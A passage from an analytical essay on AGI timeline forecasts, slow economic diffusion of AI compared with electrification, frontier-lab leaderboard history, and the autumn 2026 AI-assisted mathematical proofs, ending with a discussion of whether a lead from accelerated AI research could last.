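| Metaculus | About 2070, stated in 2020 | 2033, stated in 2026 | About 6 years earlier |
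| Kokotajlo | 2070, stated in 2018 | 2050, stated in early 2020 | At least 10 years earlier |
| Erdil | 2073, stated in 2023 | 2040, stated in 2026 | About 11 years earlier |

Musk's forecasts appear in Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of AI predictions, and in *Timeline of AI timelines*. The early Metaculus date is based on the median of 50 years that 80,000 Hours reports for 2020. Kokotajlo's two dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the first is a guess based on a probability he gave at the time. Erdil's earlier date comes from *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* and was for transformative AI rather than full automation, so his dates could differ partly because he was forecasting different events.

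Only Musk's predicted date moved later over time, and even he lengthened the wait he predicted rather than keeping it the same. Erdil's median forecast in 2023 was fifty years away, so his current forecast of fourteen years can't be a lifelong habit. But, as with Hassabis's revisions, a large change in one direction isn't evidence of skill.

A single "ten to fifteen years" from someone with no earlier forecasts is harder to judge. It may reflect the wording of the question, which Sarma and colleagues find can by itself shift estimates by ten to fifteen years. It may also reflect a plan. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes human-level AGI as "a concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organisations, but a target is not an estimate of how likely something is. The speaker can remove the doubt by writing down a calendar year and the reasons for it.

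In 2009, before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg predicted human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036 (Al Fin, *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, 2009). He expected computing power to stop being the obstacle by about 2020, and thought researchers would probably build learning systems able to do the work of the brain's cortex within ten years. Al Fin replied that intelligence is not an algorithm and that AI needed new paradigms, which is close to what LeCun argues now.

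At the end of 2011 Legg left his forecast unchanged, barring something like a nuclear war. He also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years that would learn to see, hear, move and use language at a basic level, rather than rely on built-in rules. Readers who checked in 2019 found separate systems with each ability but none that combined them. Some of them later counted DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, as the proto-AGI. By that count, his prediction was about three years too early.

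In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance by 2028, according to CNA, and thought it premature to claim that anyone had already built AGI. But he now specifies "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI, which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later, or roughly 2031 to 2034, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. His 2009 wording, "human level", could have meant either, so it is hard to know whether he is still forecasting the same event or an easier one to achieve.

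Legg's consistency is also weak evidence that his date is right. Many people made forecasts around 2010, and those who chose 2015 or 2020 no longer attract attention. His forecast is more useful as an example of how to make one, because he gave a year, a range and reasons, which anyone can compare with what has happened by the end of 2028. He has never treated that year as the point when society changes. ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* reports that he told an audience in March 2024 that AGI might come soon but that practical deployment was "decades away", because costs would have to fall and robots would have to mature.

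## Estimating the delay between a capability and broad social effects

A gap of decades between AGI and its practical deployment, like the one Legg described, has a precedent in electric power. Factories first used electric motors in 1884. At the turn of the century, steam engines still supplied around 80% of the power that drove machinery, according to Devine (1983), and electric motors reached about 78% only in 1929. David (1990) adds that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. By then, some engineers already foresaw how electricity would change factories, shops and homes.

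### Why factories took so long

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine usually turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Owners who bought electric motors mostly kept this arrangement and used each motor to turn a section of shafting for a group of machines. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the larger gains to giving each machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so a firm could put up a lighter, single-storey building, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and shut down one department without stopping the others.

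Most owners waited because their old plants still worked and replacing them would have lost money. Several things then changed at about the same time. Large regional power stations made electricity much cheaper after 1914–17, partly because political changes had freed utilities from regulation by individual towns. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages relative to prices were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier. The 1920s were also a good time to invest in new plants.

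Productivity in US manufacturing (output relative to labour and capital) grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. When this surge began, electricity supplied just over half of factory power, and 35 years had passed since a factory first used an electric motor.

This is only one case, and David and Wright partly credit the labour market, so 35 years is only a rough measure of how long electricity needed. Delays may also be getting shorter. IMF (2025) describes the productivity gains from computing and communications as unprecedented in speed and size compared with the early impact of steam.

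### What slows AI down

A firm can start using a new AI model on the day of its release, without constructing a new building. But the firm still has to work out which tasks to hand over, train staff, connect the model to its records and decide who checks the results. It pays for this work long before it earns any money from it.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show how such spending distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 1,000 units a year, and it moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI. Output drops to 900 units, so measured productivity falls from 10 units per person to 9. Statisticians count the ten workers' wages but not the value of the new procedures they are building. If all 100 later return to production and make 1,150 units, measured productivity rises 28% from its low point but is only 15% above where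 it started.

After correcting for this kind of investment in computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. In a 2018 working paper, they found that the same correction for AI was still small but growing. The J-curve also makes slow adoption hard to interpret, because flat productivity could mean that firms are preparing for later gains or that AI isn't much use to them.

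Unreliable AI adds to the delay. If an AI system gets each step of a twenty-step process right 95% of the time, it completes the process without error only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, this rises to 82%. A firm that has to answer for mistakes will keep people checking the work in both cases, which uses up some of the time that AI saves. Sarma and colleagues list further obstacles that better models may not remove, including regulatory approval, legal liability, missing infrastructure and opposition from workers.

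Work that AI does not speed up can also hold back the rest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. If coding took 36% of the time needed for a release, making it 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30%, which could explain the gap. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%, unless firms also sped up design, testing and approval. The study also found no matching rise in downloads, and new programs have no broad effect on society if nobody downloads them.

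### How many firms use AI, and for how much

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% did from December 2025 to May 2026. The rate was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and about 14% in retail.

Other surveys give much higher figures, mostly because their respondents and questions differ. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the firms by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) includes a survey of individuals. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) covers a study of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman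 Sachs survey of businesses that had been through the bank's training programme. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* counts small firms that have ever tried AI.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | US firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 17–20% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
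| Allen | Individuals who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| @IT | Firms in four countries that use any AI technology | 69% (US: 78%) |
| The Tribune | Small businesses from the Goldman Sachs programme that use AI | 86% |
| PYMNTS | Small businesses that have ever tried AI | 88% |

A forecaster who took the first figure from one row and a later figure from another would wrongly infer explosive growth. They could make the same mistake within the Census series. Until November 2025 the bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about use in "any business function", which also covers tasks such as drafting emails.

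Short runs of data can also mislead. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, from late 2025, used the older Census question to estimate that the employment-weighted rate of AI use had fallen by a percentage point to 11%. It also cited a survey in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. Adoption seemed to have stalled, but the Census figure rose again in 2026.

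Most of this use is shallow. The executives in the four-country study used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% never used it. Only 15% of the Goldman Sachs businesses had fully integrated AI into their core operations. Todd estimates that 5.7% of work tasks were done with AI's help at the end of 2025, though this was more than the 4% that most forecasters had expected.

### Effects on profits and jobs

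In the four-country study, 89% of firms reported that AI had not affected their productivity between 2023 and 2025, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%.

Managers' impressions are weak evidence in either direction. Sarma and colleagues describe a METR trial of early 2025 AI tools in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR's later trial found a small gain, so the tools have probably improved, but people may still misjudge how much the tools help.

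The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is among young people. In an August 2026 update of their Stanford study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. One possible reason is that firms avoid hiring more often than they dismiss people. Small firms in the PYMNTS survey were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay somebody off. This would barely change national unemployment figures at first, because the people affected never had the job. The gap could also have other causes, such as a slump in hiring at technology companies.

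Revenue, however, has grown faster than superforecasters expected. According to Todd, they predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it had reached $100 billion by July. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that people are adopting AI faster than they adopted most earlier technologies.

Customers presumably expect to get more from AI than they pay for it, so revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a count of users. But $100 billion in revenue is only about 0.3% of annual US output, even if every dollar came from the United States. AI companies can therefore grow extremely fast while the wider economy hardly changes. Todd finds no large effects on GDP or employment so far.

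### Extending the adoption curve

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped logistic curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. On such a curve the odds of adoption (users divided by non-users) grow by the same percentage in every period. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of US firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, on the same Census question. The calculation goes like this:

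1. Turn both shares into odds. These are 18/82, or 0.220, and 22/78, or 0.282.
2. Divide the later odds by the earlier ones. The odds grew by a factor of 1.28 in eight months.
3. At 50% adoption the odds are 1, which is 3.5 times the present figure. Growing that much takes five periods of eight months, or 40 months, which ends around the end of 2029.
4. At 90% the odds are 9, which is 32 times the present figure. That takes almost fourteen periods, until autumn 2035.

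| Assumption | Half of firms use AI | 90% of firms use AI |
|---|---|---|
| The slope stays the same | End of 2029 | Autumn 2035 |
| The slope doubles | Spring 2028 | Spring 2031 |
| The slope halves | Spring 2033 | Start of 2045 |
| The slope fits the data, but only 60% of firms will ever use AI | Mid-2031 | Never |

The slope would be half as steep if the true shares were 19% and 21%, and twice as steep if they were 16% and 24%, and the survey can't reliably distinguish between these cases. Firms' own plans help somewhat in predicting adoption over short periods. Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that adoption at the end of June matched this. In the winter survey behind *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, and this was also close to the actual figure.

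Judging by growth in the odds of use, AI is spreading faster than electricity did, but the two measures aren't directly comparable. The odds of a firm using AI are growing about 46% a year, while the odds for electric power in factories grew roughly 15% a year between 1899 and 1929. The AI figure counts much lighter use. It includes any firm where one employee asked a chatbot a question last week, whereas the electrical figure is electricity's share of all the power that drove machinery.

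So half of firms using AI by 2029 would not mean that society had changed by then. The productivity surge from electrification began when about half of the power was electric. The equivalent point for AI might be when it does half of the work it is suited to, and AI gives some help with 5.7% of tasks, which is far short of that.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that AI's effects will take decades even if its abilities keep improving quickly. They compare AI to electricity and don't consider themselves sceptics. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their work, Narayanan writes that transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

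A later guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology divides the path from a laboratory to society into four steps: developers improve a model, they turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change. Each step has its own speed limit. The last step is the least predictable because it requires many people to act together. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks.

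They also argue that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, less than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Similarly, most American doctors use AI, but this includes using it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

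The example of reasoning models also partly supports the other side. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of these models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model type automatically. A change to the product removed a barrier that users had not overcome in a year. They would presumably reply that changing how people choose a model is trivial compared with reorganising a hospital.

Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes the trading firm Citadel Securities, which objects that commentators assume businesses will adopt AI at an accelerating rate because AI can improve itself. A better model does not make a firm's managers decide any faster. But new competitors can avoid this delay, because a start-up that organises its work around AI from the first day has no old procedures to replace, just as a factory built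 in the 1920s had no old shafts to replace.

### Could capable AI speed up its own adoption?

The main argument for a short delay is that firms could adopt AGI without redesigning themselves first, unlike earlier technologies. When a firm hires a remote worker, it gives the person an account, a manager and some tasks, and the person learns how the firm operates. An AI able to do most remote work could presumably join in the same way, ask questions, write its own instructions and fix software that got in its way. Sarma and colleagues add that commercial and geopolitical competition would push firms and governments to adopt AGI quickly.

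In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison. Machines replaced muscle power then, and people moved to mental work. If machines take over mental work too, it isn't clear what people would move to.

This argument is strongest for work done entirely on a computer and weaker where the obstacle lies outside the firm. An AI lawyer can't shorten a court's waiting list, and a drug designed by AI still has to go through trials with patients. Narayanan and Kapoor think that such limits apply to AI development too, and therefore that self-improving AI would not lead to superintelligence. But they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's finding that AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's research makes this concession more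 important now than when they wrote it.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* asks whether anyone can develop AGI "in an ivory tower". If AI can learn some skills only by doing real jobs, slow adoption would delay the capability as well as its effects. If laboratories can teach AI everything it needs, adoption could begin with a system already as good as an experienced employee.

### Forecasts of the effects

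Economists mostly expect modest effects. Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise productivity across the economy by no more than about 0.7% over ten years. He based this on the tasks that AI seemed able to take over at the time, so the estimate is of little use for predicting the effects of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor say their own expectations for AI's effect on jobs are near the aggressive end of the range among economists.

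The executives in the four-country study expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% in total between 2026 and 2028. American executives expect a 2.3% productivity gain. But 60% of the firms expect no effect on productivity. A separate sample of US employees expects AI to increase employment by 0.5%.

LEAP's forecasts for 2040 are much bolder. Among experts who answered both surveys, the share who thought AI would most likely be as important as electricity in 2040 rose from 38% in summer 2025 to 53% in spring 2026. Superforecasters' most common comparison changed from credit cards to electricity. If AI's spread began with ChatGPT in late 2022, it will have had about 18 years by 2040. In 1902, 18 years after the first factory motor, steam still drove most machinery. So the panellists either expect AI to spread much faster than electricity did or were rating its eventual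 importance.

### Data that would separate the two views

Current figures on use and productivity fit both positions, and Narayanan and Kapoor observe that each side has become more certain as evidence has accumulated. Data on whether the delay shrinks as AI improves would be more useful.

| What to measure | If AI is a normal technology | If capable AI speeds up its own adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a model's release to routine use of its new abilities at work | Stays about the same from one generation to the next | Gets shorter with each generation |
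| Growth in output compared with growth in activity, such as software downloads compared with code | Lags until firms reorganise | Catches up without much reorganisation |
| Employment in jobs that people can do entirely from home | Falls slowly, if at all | Falls sharply soon after AI can do the work |
| Productivity in existing firms compared with start-ups built around AI | Start-ups lead for many years | Existing firms catch up quickly |

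The effects would appear first in remote jobs, because automating them requires no robots or new buildings. If an AI system could do most of a remote job reliably and cheaply, and five years later employers still hired as many people for it, that would be strong evidence for a long delay. If hiring instead fell sharply within a year or two, that would be strong evidence against the comparison with electricity. Sarma and colleagues doubt that today's data can settle the question, because the disagreement is about systems far more capable than any firms have yet tried to use.

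## Estimating which organisation will be first

The everyday claim is only that "some company" will make the breakthrough. A forecaster who wants to name the company has to separate three questions: who leads now, who will reach AGI first, and whether that organisation will then be the only one with AGI. Published test scores roughly answer the first. The second is a forecast about a later year, when the order may have changed. The third depends on how far behind the organisation's rivals are when it reaches AGI.

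### Who has led so far

Epoch AI lists every model that has set a record on its capabilities index, the ECI, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. GPT-4 held the record for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus beat it. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the record, starting with Claude 3 Opus, for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times.

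That count is for models, and a company often breaks its own record, as OpenAI did when GPT-5 overtook o3-pro. Counting by company gives only eight changes:

| Lead began | Company | Model that took the lead | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 72 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
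| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 194 |
| 25 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 216 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 180, up to 9 June 2026 |

From the end of GPT-4's long run in the lead to 9 June 2026, OpenAI led on 80% of days, Anthropic on 15% and Google on 5%. Including GPT-4's run raises OpenAI's share to 86%. No other company led on any day.

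Some of these leads were too small to mean much. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both released record-breaking models, 0.3 points apart, and the table omits that change of lead. The table stops on 9 June because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that day. Epoch AI's table puts Fable 5 at 161.0, just below GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, while ProPakistani reports that Epoch AI's live ranking had Fable 5 ahead by 161 to 160. Each model's error range runs from about 158 to 170, so the index can't show which was better. Counting the same-day change and Fable 5 would bring the total to eleven changes.

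Many of OpenAI's records also belong to "Pro" versions, which use more computing for each answer. Leaving these versions out barely changes the count, because Anthropic gains only one week, in April 2026. But it reduces OpenAI's lead to less than one point from December 2025 to mid-April, and the whole field gains a point in about a month.

In September GPT-6 Astra put OpenAI well ahead with 167. By late November the best model depended on the task. A weekly review by thezvi quotes one user who said only Google's Gemini Neon could solve their hardest problems, and the journalist Kelsey Piper, who found Google's models unbeatable at running an experiment and analysing the results. The review's "runaway winner" for writing fiction was Astra.

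### Why today's leader is a weak guide

Eight changes of company in 39 months is about two and a half a year. A simple model shows how quickly such changes make today's order irrelevant. Suppose four companies compete, the lead changes hands *c* times a year on average, and each change passes it to one of the other three with equal probability. The chance that today's leader is also the leader in *t* years is then:

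¼ + ¾ × e^(−4*ct*/3)

| Average pace of change | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 changes a year (the recent pace) | 39% | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| One change every two years | 79% | 64% | 28% | 25% |
| One change every five years | 91% | 82% | 45% | 30% |

If the lead keeps changing hands at the recent pace, today's leader will have almost no advantage after a year. Even if the lead changed only once every two years, a five-year forecast based on today's leader would do barely better than picking one of the four organisations at random.

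The assumption that all four companies are equally strong is wrong for this period, because OpenAI regained the lead every time it lost it. While leading, OpenAI lost the lead at a rate of about 1.4 times a year, compared with 8.6 times a year for its rivals. If both rates continued, OpenAI would lead 86% of the time in the long run, and whether it leads today would change its chance of leading in six months by less than one percentage point.

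The history of who usually leads could be much more informative than the name of the current leader. However, that history contains eight changes of leader over three years, and a forecast for 2037 to 2041 depends on those rates lasting for more than a decade.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters evidently don't expect them to last. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was the favourite in Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) in November 2025 and was still the favourite in June 2026, although Anthropic had gained eight percentage points. The table compares these forecasts with *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, a small market on Manifold, and with the record on the ECI.

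| | Metaculus, November 2025 | Metaculus, June 2026 | Manifold, November 2025 | Days in the lead, February 2024 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 35% | 33% | 24% | 5% |
| Anthropic | 18% | 26% | 12% | 15% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 22% | 29% | 80% |
| Anyone else | 26% | 19% | 35% | 0% |

OpenAI led on four days in five, yet the Metaculus crowd gives it less than the quarter it would get if four companies had equal chances. There are several possible reasons for this:

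- AGI may be many years away, and over that time an advantage in money and chips could matter more than an advantage in recent models. Alphabet designs its own AI chips and can pay for research from its advertising profits.
- The ECI measures language models. The harder Metaculus definition of AGI includes assembling a model car, and Google has worked on robots for years.
- The index covers only models that somebody outside the company has been able to test, so it favours companies that release early.
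- The crowd may simply be wrong. Only 78 people had answered by June, and they have little to gain from being right about a question that stays open until 2075.

Alphabet's money and chips are probably the best reason to favour it in a long-range forecast, but not in a short-range one. For AGI in 2028, money that a company has yet to spend matters little, and OpenAI's record deserves more weight than the crowd gives it. For AGI in 2040, unspent money probably matters a lot, and OpenAI's record probably deserves less weight than the crowd gives it.

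Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. OpenAI is the favourite in the Manifold market on who will first *reveal* AGI, which pays out on whoever has made the most progress if nobody has revealed it by 2030. The Information reports that Google DeepMind is the favourite in two other Manifold markets, on who will *develop* AGI first. This difference would make sense if traders think that OpenAI announces things sooner and that Google is stronger over a longer period.

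Two older questions show how such forecasts turn out. In April 2025 the Manifold market *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?* gave OpenAI 32% and Google 17%. OpenAI did lead the ECI on 31 December, but Google had been ahead three weeks earlier. On the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, the question *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* drew forecasts of 29% for OpenAI, 17% for Google and 28% for "another organization". Another organisation won. A forecast that named only the favourite would have been wrong, but the crowd did reasonably well because it had given that much probability to organisations not on the list.

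### Testing the usual predictors

People who name a company usually point to its compute, money, staff, data or research. Past results allow a rough test of each.

Among companies that already have a lot of compute, the amount they use is a poor guide to which company is ahead. By Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, more than seven times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-5. Grok 4 scored 147, and GPT-5, released a month later, scored 150. xAI's Grok 3 took about a hundred times as much compute as R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, but scored slightly lower. R1 was a reasoning model, which probably explains most of the difference.

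DeepSeek's later results show the limits of competing with less compute. A clever method brought R1 within three points of the leading model at release, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, was between eleven and twelve points behind. Compute seems to determine which companies can compete much more than which of them wins.

Money and staff can close a gap quickly. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was twelve points behind the best model. Meta then rebuilt its AI group under Alexandr Wang, and a year later its Muse Spark was about three points behind, though Meta still hasn't led. xAI has lost ground. Its Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3 in July 2025, but by April 2026 its best model was nine points behind the leader. In November thezvi suggested that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, should probably give up and "serve the compute", meaning rent it to others.

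Little evidence suggests that private data determines which organisation leads. Meta has never led despite having the posts of billions of people, and Anthropic has led twice without a search engine or social network. Data from robots or from AI agents at work might matter more in future, but no organisation has yet gained a visible lead from it.

Google's history is the best test of whether a research record predicts which organisation will be first. In 2017 its researchers published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI used it for its first GPT model the following year and released ChatGPT in November 2022, when Google had not yet opened its own chatbot, LaMDA, to the general public. A forecaster in 2017 who relied on research records would have chosen Google, but Google did not top the ECI until March 2025.

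Google lost its advantage from the Transformer partly because it published the idea. Frontier developers now publish much less, so a company that makes a comparable discovery today could keep its advantage for longer. An organisation's research record is therefore a somewhat better predictor of whether it will be first than the Transformer case suggests, but it is also harder for outsiders to observe.

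An organisation's willingness to release its technology predicts whether it will appear to be first much better than it predicts whether it will actually be first. Releasing ChatGPT made OpenAI famous and brought in users and money, but it did not show that OpenAI was the only company with the technology.

### What unreleased models hide

If the best scores rise by 14 points a year, a company that waits four months to release a model looks nearly five points weaker than it is. Gemini 3 Pro led OpenAI by only three points in November 2025, so a difference in release policy can make the company that is behind appear to be ahead.

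On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports that he had worked with an internal version of Claude, which the public could not use.

Outsiders did not expect the Riemann Hypothesis to be proved so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that AI would solve any further problem of that rank by the end of the year. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who noted that forecasters were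 still predicting 2035 a week before the announcement.

At least two people at Anthropic probably knew about the Riemann Hypothesis result before the public did. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge made the discovery late on 15 November and messaged Dario Amodei to ask whether he could announce it, because the company was about to list its shares. The delay was only five days, but a company that had built AGI would have stronger reasons to wait, including safety tests, fear of regulation and the advantage of using the system before anyone else knew.

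### Will the first organisation be alone?

Sociologists of science have long doubted that discoveries depend on one person or team. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Calculus and natural selection are famous examples. Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that this is the normal pattern. He thought that for many discoveries credited to one person, others had been close to the same result and stopped when they heard the news.

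A list of this kind can't show how common multiple discovery is, because nobody has a matching list of the discoveries that only one person could have made. The answer also depends on how similar two results must be to count as the same discovery. But today's AI companies closely fit the conditions that Ogburn, Thomas and Merton had in mind, which were shared knowledge and many people working on one problem. They use similar chips and methods, and staff move between them.

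Published scores support the same conclusion. The last column below gives the month by which another company's model, or an earlier leader, had passed each company's best score as of mid-June 2026.

| Company | Best model | ECI | A leading model had passed this score by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | April 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | February 2026 |
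| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | December 2025 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | November 2025 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | November 2025 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 | August 2025 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | August 2025 |

Eight companies were therefore within about a year of the front. Some of them also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so others can run and modify the models. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. This may understate the gap, since GLM-5.2, an open model, was seven months behind by the measure in the table.

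### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

Mathematics is a more direct test, because several organisations tried to solve the same famous problems within a few weeks and the criteria for success are unusually clear.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Result | Checking status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | OpenAI | A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for moving fluids | Written in a language that a computer can check; appeared correct in November, but experts had not fully vetted it |
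| 6 October | OpenAI | The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full one | Published among hundreds of results; a leading expert speaks of it as proved |
| 20 November | Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University | A stronger Navier–Stokes result | Announced |
| 20 November | Alpöge, with Claude | The Riemann hypothesis | Certified by computer the next day; peer review still to come |
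| 20 November | Alpöge, with Claude | A generalised Riemann hypothesis | Claimed; the certificate covers only the original version |
| 20 November | Alessandro Maria Masullo, without AI | The Riemann hypothesis | An unfinished draft of about 940 pages |
| Late November | Anthropic | VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem | Reported by thezvi |
| Late November | Google | Further proofs | Reported by thezvi |

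The statuses of the two OpenAI results come from Head Topics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* and Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. Among the three companies, the evidence is weakest for Google, because it rests on a blogger's passing remark.

The Riemann proof has had the most thorough check. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain the language and its library of mathematics describe four tests:

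1. The library already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, by different authors and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

This makes an error very unlikely, although the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for solving the problem, has not decided whether Alpöge qualifies. Its rules also require publication and two years of scrutiny.

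The Navier–Stokes solutions are evidence of near-simultaneous discovery, but weaker evidence than their dates suggest. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* recounts that Buckmaster posted about his progress with Alpöge only hours before OpenAI's announcement, and that he had held back one result because Lean had not yet verified it. But Buckmaster also described his dealings with OpenAI, and the two sides disagreed about credit. OpenAI denied wrongdoing. Both efforts may also have drawn on the same earlier human work, so they may not have been fully independent.

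OpenAI published an important step towards proving the Riemann hypothesis six weeks before Anthropic had the full proof. Jonathan Keating, another Oxford mathematician, called Anthropic's proof a "very big leap forward" from OpenAI's result. No other company has announced a full proof, so Anthropic was alone with this result, at least for a while, even though a rival had recently seemed to be ahead.

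Rivals may arrive so close together because they learn from one another, in which case a company could lengthen its lead by keeping its work secret. Or they may arrive together because they have similar models and similar amounts of compute, in which case secrecy would make much less difference. The autumn's results fit both explanations.

### How a short lead could last

The strongest reason to expect one lasting leader is that AI may speed up AI research. Suppose a follower goes through the same stages as the leader, four months later. At the ordinary pace of progress, the follower would be about five points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If AI made the leader's progress ten times as fast, the gap would be 47 points, more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. At the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR estimated for Anthropic, the gap would be only nine points.

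If nothing else changed, the follower would still reach each stage four months later. To make its lead last, the leader would therefore have to use its temporary advantage to hold the others back, or to pull further ahead in calendar time as well.

Secrecy is one way for a company to keep its lead. When a company releases a model, rivals can train their own models on the model's answers, a practice called distillation, and can see which abilities are possible. They could do neither if the company used its best system only for its own research. But the company would then give up revenue it needs to buy chips, unless it could sell weaker models instead.

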